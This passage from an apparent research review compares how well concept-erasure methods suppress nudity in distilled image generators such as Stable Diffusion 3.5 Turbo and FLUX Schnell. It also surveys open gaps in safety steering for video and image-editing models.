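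Ziv and Sharif tested only safety methods that change the model's weights, not ones that steer during sampling, so their results on protection apply only to erasure. The table shows the share of images that NudeNet still flagged after erasure.

| Erasure method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Its student, Turbo | FLUX Dev | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 32.3% | 25.6% | 32.8% |
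| ESD | 8.2% | 15.0% | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| EraseAnything | 14.8% | 29.9% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 22.5% | 21.1% | 27.8% |

After erasure, every student still produces more unsafe images than its teacher, but the students also start from higher rates. EraseAnything clearly failed on Turbo, where it removed only 7% of the detections, compared with 39% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. UCE removed a larger share from Turbo (30%) than from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (24%).

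Ziv and Sharif found two likely causes. First, small changes to the latent or the weights alter the predictions of heavily distilled generators more than those of full-step ones. The effect is about 2 times as large for Turbo, and 4 to 5 times as large for FLUX Schnell as for FLUX Dev. Second, distillation distorts the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, which ESD subtracts. For "nudity", this difference in Turbo had a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with the same difference in its teacher.

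Ziv and Sharif did not test steering, but both of their findings have implications for it. A generator that is sensitive to changes in the latent may also overreact to a correction. Methods that steer using the generator's own predictions, such as the Steering Fields of Facchiano and colleagues, depend on the kind of difference that distillation distorts. Steering with an outside model does not use that difference, so it could have an advantage on distilled generators.

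Ziv and Sharif's own erasure method, DICE, is designed for few-step generators. It trains on the student's finished images mixed with noise at all levels, and penalises departures from the student's original predictions. About five minutes of training on one graphics card lowered the rate from 32.3% to 3.2% for Turbo and from 23.5% to 4.6% for FLUX Schnell. Under Ring-A-Bell attacks, NudeNet still flagged 12.3% of Turbo's images and 31.9% of FLUX Schnell's. These rates are not comparable with VESFlow's 15.2% because the generators, prompts and NudeNet cut-offs differ.

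### Video and image editing

No published work appears to have tested an outside model's gradient as a safety measure on video or image-editing generators. The closest work on video safety, *Pulling The REINS* (2026), steers nine video models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. The direction comes from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and no outside model evaluates the frames during sampling.

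Steering video with an outside model takes a lot of memory, since the program has to decode and score many frames and then backpropagate through them. *TITAN-Guide* (2025) reduces the memory needed for gradient guidance of text-to-video models by estimating gradients with forward passes. A safety score could in principle supply the gradient, but it is an open question whether this would remove harmful content from video.

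*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) examines whether existing image-editing systems block unsafe requests, taking into account both the uploaded picture and the instruction. It tests refusal, not steering. Facchiano and colleagues extend Steering Fields to image editing, but without an outside safety model.

This gap matters because removing the clothes from a photograph of a real person is an editing task. Steering would also need a different threshold for editing, since the uploaded picture affects the score from the beginning. A program could compare the score of each clean estimate with that of the original photograph and make a correction only when the score has increased. It would then not interfere when a user changes the background of a medical picture, but would still respond to nudity that an edit adds.
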